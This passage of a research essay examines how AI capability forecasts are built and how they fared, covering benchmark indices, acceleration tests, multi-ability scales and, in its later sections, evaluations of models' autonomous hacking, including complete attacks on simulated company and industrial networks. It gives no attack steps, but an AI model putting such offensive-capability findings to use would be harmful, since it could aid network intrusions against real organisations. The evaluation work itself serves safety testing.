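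The newer line gives an index score of 168 for 12 November 2026, with a 90% interval from 164 to 174. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, both released that month, now lead the index, so they probably score at least 166. But Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that neither model met Epoch's standard for an employee on tasks from Epoch's own work. A forecaster can correctly predict a model's index score without knowing which practical tasks the model can do.

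### When the trend changes

The forecasts in the table cover a period of less than a year, during which progress stayed steady. Ho and colleagues also tried a harder case, fitting a trend to models from before September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models. That trend slightly underestimated progress over the following year.

The error grows if a forecaster keeps using the old trend. Epoch AI found that non-reasoning models had improved by about 6 points a year. Extended to June 2026, that trend reaches about 144, but Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 that month. The difference is about 16 months of progress at the new rate. A forecaster in early 2024 couldn't have avoided this error by collecting more benchmark scores, because the error came from a change in how developers trained their models.

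The ECI also changes when Epoch recalculates it, since each new score can affect the estimates for every model and benchmark. OpenAI's o3 scored about 144 in an early version of the index and 147 in the September 2026 version. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes a newer method with better-justified uncertainty estimates. To judge an old forecast fairly, researchers need to compare scores from the same version, or at least convert between versions.

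### Compute and model families

A forecast from dates assumes that compute and training methods will keep improving at their recent pace. A developer planning a much larger model might prefer to forecast from compute. Ho and colleagues used the equation

C = k ln F + b

where F is training compute, k shows how much capability rises with compute, and b reflects the quality of the training method. They estimated k from three families of Meta's LLaMA models, each trained with one method. The values ranged from 0.12 to 0.20, with an average of 0.168.

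Forecasts vary widely across this range of k. To gain 10 ECI points, or 0.43 units, a developer would need exp(0.43/k) times as much compute. That is about 35 times at the lowest k, 13 times at the average and 8.5 times at the highest.

Training methods add more uncertainty. The researchers estimated that the compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year, but their results ranged from no fall to a fiftyfold fall.

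A forecaster cannot estimate a new family's k from a single model. Sloth, a method from Felipe Maia Polo and colleagues (2024), addresses this by sharing information across families. It assumes that a few underlying skills, such as reasoning and following instructions, determine scores on many benchmarks. Families differ in how efficiently they turn compute into these skills, but the formula is otherwise the same for all of them. A forecaster can then estimate a new family's efficiency from one small model's results and use the formula to predict the scores of its larger models.

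Sloth would fail if a model family's advantage changed with size, for example because its training data helped small models more than large ones. Forecasters cannot detect such a change by testing only one small model from the family.

### Detecting an acceleration

Forecasters want to notice quickly when a trend stops holding. Ho and colleagues fitted two straight lines to the best models' scores, letting the data determine the date where the lines meet. They counted an acceleration as detected when the second line was at least twice as steep as the first.

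In tests on simulated models whose progress suddenly doubled in speed, the method detected the change within two to three months when there was a moderate amount of noise. When progress did not speed up, the method still reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average, and up to 54% in some conditions.

Suppose progress accelerates in 10 of 100 periods and the method detects all ten. At a false-alarm rate of 38%, it would also raise about 34 false alarms in the other 90 periods, so fewer than one alarm in four would be real. The researchers recommend using the method only to flag possible accelerations for investigation.

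On real data, it placed a change in April 2024, when progress rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year, a 1.95-fold increase that fell just short of the threshold. Epoch AI later reported a similar acceleration of 90% in the same month. It also reported a 40% acceleration in October 2024 on a different measure, time horizon (the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate). Agreement between two measures is better evidence than either alone, although both include results from many of the same models.

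Anthropic used a version of this test in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which reports the model's safety tests. Anthropic wanted to know whether AI was speeding up its own research enough to double the pace of progress. It built its own index from about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, so the scores aren't comparable with the public ECI.

The company fitted two lines to the ability scores of its best models over time, one before and one after a change in slope. It tried placing the change at each of the three models before Mythos Preview. The second line was between 1.86 and 4.3 times as steep as the first, depending on the model chosen. This wide range is unsurprising because the second line was fitted to only a few models and its slope depended heavily on Mythos Preview.

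Mythos Preview's score was also uncertain because most of the benchmarks were too easy for it. If a model passes nearly everything, its results show that it is above the benchmarks' level but not how far above. Anthropic repeated the calculation 100 times, each time with a random 80% of the benchmarks, and the model's score varied a good deal. Anthropic named the choice of benchmarks as its greatest source of uncertainty.

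Anthropic accepted that its progress had sped up but concluded that AI assistance was not responsible for a doubling. It gave these reasons:

- Staff who had worked on the improvements attributed them to human research, with little help from the AI models available at the time.
- The steeper line reflects work done before Mythos Preview existed, so it can't show how much that model will speed up later research.
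- In a survey, technical staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, but research also needs compute, and Anthropic calculated that overall progress would less than double.
- When the company checked early reports that the model had made major research contributions, the contributions turned out to be smaller than first thought or different in kind.

The interviews are the most direct evidence, but Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot publish the details that would let others check them. The index showed only that something had changed, so Anthropic had to look elsewhere for the cause. Anyone extending the steeper line into the future also needs to know the cause, because a single improvement in training might raise one model above the trend and leave the next ones no further ahead, while AI that speeds up research could make the line steeper with each model.

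### Why single benchmarks are harder to predict

The strongest objection to forecasting from an ability scale is that individual benchmarks may not improve smoothly even when the overall index does. Lourie, Hu and Cho re-examined 46 tasks and found that 28 did not follow a smooth trend as models grew. A curve from item response theory always rises with ability, so it can't describe a task on which scores fall and then recover. It can describe a sudden jump if the task's discrimination parameter is high, but it can't forecast one.

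Data that Epoch AI published with an early version of the ECI show that models with similar ECIs can score very differently on a single benchmark. Falcon-40B and a small coding model from the Qwen family both had an ECI of about 104, but on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems, Falcon-40B scored 25% and the Qwen model scored 66%. GPT-5 mini and o3 both had an ECI of about 144, but on FrontierMath, a much harder mathematics benchmark, GPT-5 mini scored 20% and o3 scored 10%.

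One of the two main replies to the objection is that the irregularity comes partly from marking answers right or wrong, and that probabilities change more smoothly. Truong and colleagues found that using probabilities improved their forecasts on several benchmarks. But they still found no useful trend on three of the ten, so better measurement doesn't solve the whole problem.

The other reply is that irregularities tend to cancel out across many benchmarks. If predictions for 38 benchmarks were each independently off by 10 points, their average would be off by only about 10/√38, or 1.6 points. This explains how the ECI can be predictable when many of its components are not.

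Averaging helps with forecasting general capability, but not with forecasting one dangerous capability. Ho and colleagues suggest that when the question is about a single benchmark, it may be better to extrapolate directly from that benchmark's data. This requires models to have already made some progress on the benchmark.

### Skills that no model has begun to pass

If every model fails an item, we can't measure its difficulty from their scores, so placing it on the scale requires other information. The models all score zero whether it needs one more year of progress or ten.

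The problem remains when models first start to succeed. Suppose the best model has a capability of 2.65 and scores 2% on a new benchmark. Many combinations of difficulty and slope fit this result equally well.

| Slope | Implied difficulty | Years until a 50% score, at 0.55 units a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.5 | 7.1 |
| 3 | 3.9 | 2.4 |
| 5 | 3.4 | 1.4 |

A second model's score can in principle determine the slope, but small differences between low scores are unreliable. Epoch AI's early ECI data let us test this in hindsight on OTIS Mock AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had an ECI of 130 and scored 7%. To find the slope, we need a weaker model's score too.

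GPT-4 had an ECI of 125.7 and scored 1%. A curve through GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet reaches 50% at an ECI of 136. Claude 2 had an ECI of 119.9 and scored 3%, and a curve through Claude 2 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet reaches 50% at an ECI of 159. If ECI rises 14 points a year, a 50% score is five months away on the first curve and just over two years away on the second.

Models actually reached 50% at an ECI of about 137. The first forecast was nearly right, but a forecaster in 2024 would have had no good reason to prefer it. A couple of lucky answers could explain why Claude 2 did better than GPT-4.

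Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because most scores on them lie on the flat bottom of the curve. If so, models will pass these benchmarks sooner than the scale predicts, which is more dangerous than passing them later. They also found that a straight line cut off at 0% and 100% fits their data as well as the S-shaped curve. The two shapes differ most near 0%, so we can't tell from existing scores which better predicts the first successes.

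### What could place an unsolved task

Repeated attempts are one source of information. If a model succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, a single attempt will almost certainly fail, but 2,500 attempts have a 92% chance of producing at least one success. With a discrimination of 1, this success rate means the task's difficulty is 6.9 points above the model's ability.

Truong and colleagues made up to 2,500 attempts at each of 120 questions with 12 models. If a model fails all 2,500 attempts at a task, its success rate is probably below 0.12%, which means the task is at least 6.7 points away on the ability scale. The failures don't show how much farther away it is. The researchers left out questions with extremely low success rates because these could not separate the models, but those questions may be the most important for forecasting.

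Testers can easily have a model attempt a mathematics question many times, but repeating a break-in that takes hours requires much more time and effort. Giving partial credit takes less effort, since testers can record how many steps of a task a model completes. But a model may complete nine steps out of ten for years without managing the last one. Testers would then need to know how difficult that step is, even though no model has yet completed it.

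Fine-tuning can also provide some successes from which to estimate a task's difficulty, since the copies that Snell and colleagues fine-tuned began to succeed before the original model did. This works only for tasks that the original model can almost do.

Human working time is the only one of these sources that doesn't require a model to make any progress. Ho and colleagues compared their capability scores with time horizons measured by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and found

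time horizon in minutes = exp(3.69C − 4.58)

For GPT-5, whose capability is 2.65, the formula gives a time horizon of about three hours. When fitted to about 60% of the models and tested on the rest, it explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon.

The formula can also convert the time a task takes a skilled person into the capability a model needs. For a task that takes a working month of 160 hours, a model needs a capability of about 3.73, or an ECI of about 175, to have a 50% chance of completing it. Epoch's trend line for reasoning models would reach that level in about May 2027. BRIDGE, a method published in 2026, also relates a task's difficulty to the time people need for it, so testers could estimate the task's place on the scale before any model passes it.

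Such a date depends on assumptions that are hard to check. METR measured time horizons on software tasks, and Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to models with horizons of a few hours at most, so a month-long task is far beyond the data. The formula also describes average tasks of a given length, and a particular task can be much harder for models than its length suggests. If a month-long task were as hard as an average task four times as long, the forecast date would be about seven months later.

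Testers could reduce this error by creating easier versions of the task, such as attacks on networks with fewer defences. If models already pass some of these versions, testers can check whether human working time predicts the order in which models came to pass them, and how large the errors are. They could then give a range of dates for the full task, though the range would be too narrow if the full task needed something that none of the easier versions tested.

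## Whether one scale is enough

A forecaster who places an unsolved task on a scale assumes that one number per model is enough to tell which tasks that model can do. This is true if all the tasks depend on a single ability. If they depend on several, two models can differ as Gemma and phi-2 did in mathematics, and then no single order of tasks will fit both.

Take two invented models, Elm and Fir. Elm has 4 points of knowledge and 1 point of puzzle-solving, while Fir has 1 and 4. For an even chance of success, a model needs 3 points of knowledge on an exam question and 3 points of puzzle-solving on a visual puzzle. The S-shaped curve of the Rasch model gives these pass rates:

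| Model | Exam question | Visual puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Elm | 73% | 12% |
| Fir | 12% | 73% |

The exam question is easier than the other task for Elm but harder for Fir. A one-dimensional scale would have to give both models the same ability and both tasks the same difficulty. It would predict a pass rate of about 43% for all four model-task pairs, and each prediction would be off by about 30 percentage points.

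Models as lopsided as Fir exist. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde describes training a small network for an hour and a half on abstract grid puzzles alone, with no text. It solved 44% of one set, more than many large language models. Epoch AI warns that highly specialised models may score low on its index, the ECI, even if they are very capable in their own field.

Models can acquire skills in a stable order even when those skills depend on several abilities. Suppose every developer so far has built models with two more points of knowledge than of puzzle-solving. All of them pass the exam question first, because they reach 3 points of knowledge when they have only 1 point of puzzle-solving. One number describes these models perfectly. Then a developer trains a model mainly on puzzles, and it passes the puzzle first. Nobody could have predicted this from past scores, because every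 earlier model had the same two-point gap.

### How far benchmarks agree

The main evidence for a single scale is that models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Epoch AI compared model rankings for each pair of 15 benchmarks, using the models that had scores on both. The median rank correlation was 0.73. It was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories, such as mathematics and coding.

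A model's rank in mathematics therefore predicts its rank in coding nearly as well as it predicts its rank on another mathematics test. Some pairs of benchmarks share only five models, so the individual correlations are unreliable, but the median covers 105 pairs.

The weakness of this evidence is that, as Epoch AI points out, models released years apart differ on almost any task. One of the 15 benchmarks covers models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and nearly any test would rank those two the same way. Suppose release date accounts for a share s of the variation in scores on each of two benchmarks, and r is the correlation among models of the same date. The correlation across all models is then roughly

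s + (1 − s) × r

If s is 0.5, an overall correlation of 0.73 implies that r is only 0.46. If s is 0.73, r is zero, and scores on one benchmark don't help predict how two models of the same date will compare on the other.

Kearns's (2025) master's thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, makes a similar calculation using real scores from 4,395 open models on 19 tasks, including logic problems and sarcasm detection. The average rank correlation between two tasks was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 after Kearns removed the part of each score that the number of parameters could explain. Among models of the same size, those that do well on one task still tend to do well on others, but a score on one task predicts a score on another much less well than it does across all sizes. The 0.48 may still overstate the correlation among equally advanced models, because two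 models of the same size can differ greatly in the amount and quality of their training.

### Claudiness

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses principal component analysis to look for further dimensions. This method finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that accounts for the most variation among models, then a second sum, uncorrelated with the first, that accounts for the most of the remaining variation.

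The first sum captured about half the variation. Its main weights were all positive and of similar size, so it amounts to a measure of general capability. The second had positive weights on agentic tasks, in which a model takes many steps to reach a goal, such as operating a computer or building a factory in a video game. It had negative weights on understanding video, visual physics and the hardest tier of FrontierMath. The five highest-scoring models on it were all Anthropic's Claude models and the five lowest were all OpenAI's, so Epoch nicknamed it "Claudiness".

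This second dimension was only borderline significant, since random data of the same shape would produce one almost as large. However, the method needs a complete table of scores, so Epoch filled the gaps with estimates from similar models. These estimates would tend to hide a model's unusual strengths, so the data may contain more than one weak extra dimension.

Developers' relative strengths can also change. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first overall and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second. GPT-6.2 Astra led on agentic scientific research, building interactive 3D scenes and robotics (79 points to 75), while Fable 5.2 led on physics reasoning and factual knowledge. In Epoch's earlier data, Claude models were the stronger agents and OpenAI's were better at advanced mathematics. The two sources used different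 tests, so the comparison is loose, but a forecaster could not safely have assumed that each company's strengths would persist.

Epoch offers two explanations for the large first dimension. Models may have one underlying ability, and improving it makes them better at everything. Or they may have many unrelated abilities, which developers improve together because customers want models that can do everything. Benchmark scores would look much the same either way. But if the second explanation is right, a skill appears when a developer invests in it, and a rising index is not evidence that models are closer to acquiring a skill they haven't been trained on. Epoch treats Claudiness as slight evidence for the second explanation.

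### Three dimensions, five or eight

Other researchers have found more dimensions using factor analysis, which separates the variation that tasks share from the variation specific to each task. Burnell, Hao and colleagues applied it to 29 models and 27 tasks in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023). They found three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting ordinary text). Together these explained 82% of the variation.

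The three-factor model fitted poorly, scoring 0.70 on an index where researchers usually want at least 0.90, and the language models it covers date from the GPT-3 era. But one finding is still relevant to forecasting. Language models trained to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) and worse at language modelling (−0.50). If post-training raises one ability while lowering another, a single number cannot describe its effect.

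With 60 models and 44 tasks, Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, found eight factors:

- general language understanding
- judging what follows from a text, and bias
- comprehension of long documents
- following instructions and generating text
- questions about specialist fields
- social and ethical judgement
- precision
- graduate-level reasoning

Tasks that look alike sometimes fell into different categories. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell under reasoning, while TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, fell under long documents because it mainly requires finding evidence in a text. Two models that human voters rated almost equally had clearly different skill profiles.

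The number of factors depends partly on the rule for counting them. Maimon and colleagues kept factors that explained more variation than an average single task, and aimed to explain 85% of the total. They settled on eight factors, which they describe as a practical balance for their set of tasks. Kearns kept only factors larger than those in random data, and found five among 19 tasks.

### Whether a factor is an ability

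Kearns raises a more basic objection about construct validity. Psychologists call something they cannot observe directly, such as mathematical reasoning, a construct, and a test has construct validity if its results reflect the construct. Factor analysis finds a factor wherever scores rise and fall together, whatever the reason, so finding one does not establish construct validity.

In Kearns's data, standard factor analysis produced one dominant factor that accounted for 72% of the variation the tasks shared. Model size predicted 47% of the differences between models on this factor. Kearns concludes that the factor is a proxy for size. Larger models do better at nearly everything, so the analysis produces a factor that looks like a general ability.

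To correct this, Kearns let model size influence the abilities directly and assumed an S-shaped relation between abilities and scores instead of a straight line. Three main factors then replaced the dominant one, accounting for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variation. But a version with the S-shaped relation and no information about size gave almost the same split (41%, 37% and 14%). The dominant factor therefore seems to have depended on the assumed shape of the curve, and its disappearance does not show that it had been measuring size. Kearns's full method predicted scores on unseen tasks with less error on average than an existing method, but the difference was not statistically significant.

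The objection still has force, since a real ability should not disappear when a researcher changes the shape of a curve. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* makes a similar criticism of the ECI. The index measures how well a model tends to score across benchmarks, and modelling assumptions determine the size of its steps.

A factor can be useful for forecasting even if it is not an ability. If it only tracks the scale of training, it will predict scores well as long as developers keep scaling up in the same way. But such a factor gives no reason to expect a model to gain a skill that the benchmarks do not test.

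### An index with four axes

In September 2026 the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, a research group, extended the ECI to four dimensions and placed groups of people on the same axes as the models. The expected score on a benchmark is

g + (1 − g) × σ(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + a₃θ₃ + a₄θ₄ − d)

where g is the score from guessing, the θs are the test-taker's four abilities, the a's show how much each ability counts on that benchmark, and d is its difficulty. The group named the axes after the benchmarks that depend most purely on each one.

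| Axis | Typical benchmarks | Best models in late August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | ARC-AGI, ARC-AGI-2 and VPCT (abstract and visual puzzles) | About level with skilled generalists |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | GPQA, FrontierMath, chemistry and biology questions | Above every human group |
| Agentic capabilities | Long software and freelance tasks | About level with skilled generalists |
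| Legacy question-answering | OpenBookQA, BoolQ and other old tests | Unknown, as the purest of these tests have no results for recent models |

The formula adds the abilities together, so strength in one can make up for weakness in another. If two abilities count equally, a model with 4 points of one and none of the other has the same chance of success as a model with 2 points of each. This is unrealistic for a task that needs both. The group also tried a version in which a benchmark requires all its abilities at once, but the estimation procedure did not converge. That version would suit dangerous capabilities better, since someone breaking into a network cannot replace planning with knowledge.

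The procedure had to estimate four abilities for each test-taker from about six scores, because only 6% of the cells in the table of test-takers and benchmarks were filled. Repeated runs arrived at two different sets of axes, so the researchers added two assumptions. They required some human groups, such as domain experts, to be at least as good on every axis as others, such as skilled generalists. They also favored, but did not require, estimates in which each new model in a family improved on the last. The runs still disagreed about the axes with only the first assumption, but all ten agreed with both.

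Four of the ten runs placed the human groups and 18 older or smaller models differently from the other six, but fitted the scores equally well. In the six majority runs, the best models were probably better than average people on the puzzle axis, but in the other four they were worse.

The evidence that one dimension is too few is stronger than the evidence that these four are the right ones. The researchers hid some scores and measured how much probability each version of the index assigned to them. The four-dimensional version did far better than the one-dimensional version, and about nine-tenths of the improvement remained without the two added assumptions. Part of the improvement comes from including people, whose strengths differ from those of models, so the improvement would probably be smaller for models alone.

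### Puzzles that people find easy

The puzzle axis is the hardest to fit on a single scale. In ARC-AGI, devised by the researcher François Chollet, a test-taker works out the rule behind a few examples of coloured grids and applies it to a new one. According to the human scores collected for the four-axis index, graduates in science and technology solve 98% of the original puzzles. On GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of GPQA, highly skilled people from other fields score 22%, below the 25% expected from guessing.

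For years models had the opposite profile. For example, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the company's surprise in July that GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved long-standing open problems in mathematics, scored poorly on simple two-dimensional games. The games in ARC-AGI-3 come with no instructions, so a model has to discover both the rules and the goal. People have solved all of them.

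Part of the difficulty came from how the test connected to the model. OpenAI tripled the score by letting the model keep its earlier reasoning and condense long conversations. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported a similar effect for the next model. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only its own notes, and 98.6% when the software preserved its reasoning. If we treat the benchmark as a single item with a discrimination of 1, that change made it 3.7 points easier. The estimated difficulty of such a task therefore depends on the test set-up as well as the task.

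The four-axis index's majority runs forecast that models would reach the level of domain experts on the puzzle axis by spring 2027 and pass top performers by mid-2028. Within days of the forecast, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 at a slightly lower reasoning effort and needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. In November, its successor GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to reach 100%, according to TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026).

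Scores on older puzzles also rose quickly. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning score in the yearly ARC-AGI-2 competition, where programs must run offline, rose from 24% in 2025 to 91% in 2026. The average person in the index's data scored 60% on ARC-AGI-2, though not necessarily on the same puzzles.

These results suggest the forecast was too slow, but they can't show by how much, because ARC-AGI-3 is not among the benchmarks that define the axis and the perfect score required the special set-up. The human side of the forecast is also weak, since the index has no ARC-AGI or VPCT scores for domain experts or top performers. Their positions on the puzzle axis come largely from the assumption that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything. The original puzzles could barely measure an expert's advantage anyway, because generalists already solve 98% of them.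 The forecast dates also had wide margins, so an early arrival doesn't refute the method.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3. Both tests are now too easy to show a difference between the model's abilities, so these scores don't establish that the separate puzzle dimension has disappeared. Harder tests might reveal it again.

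How hard a task is for people is a poor guide to how hard it is for models when the tasks are of different kinds. Ranking tasks by human performance would have put the ARC-AGI-3 games long before open problems in mathematics, but GPT-5.6 Sol managed the mathematics first. The ranking also depends on which people take the test, since specialists score 81% on GPQA Diamond and skilled people from other fields score 22%.

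Human difficulty predicts the order in which models acquire skills better among tasks of one kind than across different kinds. Examples are mathematics problems ranked by school grade level and software tasks ranked by how long they take people. To place a task that combines software work with something models have rarely practised, a forecaster would first need to know how well models perform on the unfamiliar part.

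## How forecasts of hacking ability have fared

Breaking into a computer network is a mixed task of this kind. It takes skills that models practise constantly, such as reading and writing code, and skills they practise less, such as avoiding detection. Hacking also has the best record of any dangerous capability for checking forecasts, because researchers have many tests of it, a scale and dated trends. This record is evidence on whether a scale built from existing models still holds for new ones and whether dangerous capabilities lie on the same scale as ordinary skills, both of which the argument assumes.

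### A scale for hacking

Epoch AI's general index, the ECI, draws on almost no cybersecurity tests. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains how the group builds a separate Cyber ECI:

1. Epoch adds 34 cybersecurity benchmarks to the general collection and estimates every model's capability and every benchmark's difficulty and slope together.
2. It keeps the benchmarks' difficulties and slopes fixed and estimates each model's capability again, this time from its cybersecurity scores alone.
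3. It puts the results on the same scale as the general index.
4. To get margins of error, it repeats the second step 2,000 times, with varied benchmark values and random resamples of each model's scores.

The first step assumes that one number per model explains both its hacking scores and its ordinary ones. The second step relaxes this by letting a model's Cyber ECI differ from its general ECI. For example, a model with a Cyber ECI of 160 and a general ECI of 155 does as well on the hacking tests as expected of a model with a general ECI of 160.

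This method is poor at detecting when all models improve faster in one field than in others. If all models improved at hacking twice as fast as at everything else, the joint estimate would mostly give the hacking benchmarks steeper slopes, and the models' cyber scores would still rise at the general pace. Epoch therefore warns against using the index to compare long-term progress between fields, though a sudden jump by one model can still show up.

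Such a jump came in the spring of 2026. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) compares new models with a straight line through the scores since early 2025. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to selected partners in April, was about 7 months ahead of the line, with a 90% interval from 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was 2 to 3 months ahead, with an interval from 1 to 5. (If the line rises 12 points a year, a model 7 points above it is 7 months ahead.)

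GPT-5.5's hacking ability may have been no more surprising than its general ability. On the general index, GPT-5.5 Pro scored 2.6 points above the 2025 trend, which is also between two and three months of progress. The forecast error is larger for Mythos Preview, and its size depends on which tests are used. Epoch traces much of Mythos Preview's lead to a few demanding benchmarks, two of which were new. Both models scored near the maximum on several older benchmarks, so a forecaster who relied on those would have seen little difference between them.

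Some people who saw no jump in hacking ability were looking at scores from an early checkpoint of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which was about level with GPT-5.5. The version that partners received in April was much stronger.

Epoch lists 34 benchmarks if each of OpenAI's 15 internal practice networks counts separately. Epoch takes the results for those networks from OpenAI's reports on its own models, so nearly half of the added tests seem to contribute nothing directly to Mythos Preview's score. This may be one reason the score's interval is so wide.

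### Finding flaws and exploiting them

An attacker has to find a flaw in some software and then work out how to exploit it. Most benchmarks in the Cyber ECI test how well a model exploits flaws, often by giving it a description of a known one. Epoch concluded that Mythos Preview was a clear advance in exploiting flaws, but was uncertain whether it was an advance in finding them.

The evidence on finding flaws is weaker. Across 21 large organisations, the number of newly recorded serious flaws was 2.4 times the 2025 level in April and 3.6 times in May. But Anthropic had also offered its partners up to $100 million in credits to search their software, and they may have found more flaws because they searched more. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget.

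Epoch's best evidence for this comes from curl, a widely used program that its maintainers had already checked with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in it and raised four false alarms. AISLE, a security start-up, reported that small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview's ability, though recognising a flaw may be easier than discovering it.

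If Epoch is right, models became good at finding flaws before they became good at exploiting them. The skills didn't have to come in this order, because a model could learn to exploit flaws that others have found. A tester who treated flaw-finding as an early sign of hacking ability would still have had some warning before April. The Cyber ECI could not have given that warning, because no benchmark of finding flaws in source code was still hard enough to tell the best models apart.

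### Time horizons for hacking

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, measures hacking ability with time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human expert time, that it can complete with an 80% success rate. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* uses a collection of self-contained tasks. AISI timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and asked experts to estimate how long the rest would take. It allows a model at most 2.5 million tokens per task. Under these conditions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a time horizon of 16 minutes.

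In November 2025, AISI estimated that the best models' time horizon doubled every 8 months. In February 2026, it estimated that the horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. A horizon that starts at one hour and doubles every T months reaches 2^(t/T) hours after t months.

| Doubling time | Horizon after one year | Horizon after two years | Time to reach 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 2.8 hours | 8 hours | 29 months |
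| 4.7 months | 5.9 hours | 34 hours | 17 months |

The forecast for a year ahead thus roughly doubled in three months. AISI also checked whether its February estimate depended on any one model by leaving out models one at a time. The resulting doubling times ranged from 4.1 to 5.0 months, which correspond to forecasts of 7.6 and 5.3 hours after a year. This range is much narrower than the gap between the November and February estimates, so a forecaster who took it as the full uncertainty would have been overconfident.

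Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either doubling time implied. If Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, was on the trend, the best model's horizon by early April 2026 should have been about 28 minutes at the slower rate and 40 minutes at the faster one. The April version of Mythos Preview solved all six of the tasks that AISI expects to take an expert eight hours or more, and did so on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time, and the sixth too once AISI lifted the token limit. A model with only an even chance on each task would solve all six just one time in 64, even with a single attempt at each.

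These tasks are too short to show how far above the trend the two models were. The longest takes an expert 12 hours, so models with horizons of 15 and 150 hours could get nearly the same results. AISI keeps the token limit partly because the models would otherwise succeed so often that it couldn't calculate a horizon. The limit probably also makes progress look slower than it is, because newer models gain more from extra tokens.

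AISI warned readers that its curve was neither a prediction nor a fixed law. Explicit forecasts of hacking scores exist, but they can be hard to judge. The *Security Forecast* in AI 2027, a scenario of rapid AI progress, forecasts scores on Cybench, a set of 40 competition exercises, and allows a model up to ten attempts at each. The Cybench scores in Epoch's index count only one attempt. A model with a 20% chance of solving each exercise on each independent attempt would score 20% with one attempt and 89% with ten.

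The time horizons give some support to the view that hacking lies on the same scale as ordinary skills. AISI calculated from METR's data that time horizons on software tasks had doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024, or every 4.0 months with Mythos Preview included. Before the spring, a forecast that hacking would improve as fast as programming would have been nearly right.

### Attacks on simulated networks

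AISI also tests whether models can carry out a whole attack. It builds simulated networks (cyber ranges) where a model must plan a long series of actions and recover from its mistakes. *The Last Ones* is a small, weakly defended company network. An attack on it takes 32 steps, which testers group into nine milestones to record partial progress, according to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026). The second network, *Cooling Tower*, represents an industrial control system and takes seven steps, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

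In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones. The first results, which gentic.news reported, were 3 successes in 10 attempts for an early version of the model and 2 in 10 for GPT-5.5. By December, AISI had reported these results:

| Network | Model | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, early version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, April version | 6 of 10 |
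| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5, later test | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, April version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | none |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The rise from three successes to six on The Last Ones could easily be luck. If both versions of Mythos Preview had the same 45% chance of succeeding on each attempt, their totals would differ by at least three about one time in four. The April version's success on Cooling Tower is better evidence that it had improved, because no other model had completed that network. AISI points out that a later checkpoint of the same model can bring a large gain. A trend with one point per model release can miss such a gain.

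The much harder Zero Energy network represents a company that does sensitive research. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) explains that the network's builders analysed likely threats, had security specialists review the design, and left no deliberate way in. Each of the two earlier networks had a planned route for models to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both Astra models succeeded in every completed run, without human help.

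GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, so its true success rate is probably above 78%. Success rates can no longer show whether it is stronger than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, but time and cost still can. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives a median of 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, against 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra.

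AISI had spent five months on the Zero Energy network and expected it to remain unsolved for much longer than it did, as its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged. Models solved it the first time AISI used it. AISI had not attached a date or probability to its expectation, but the people who held it knew both the network and the earlier models well.

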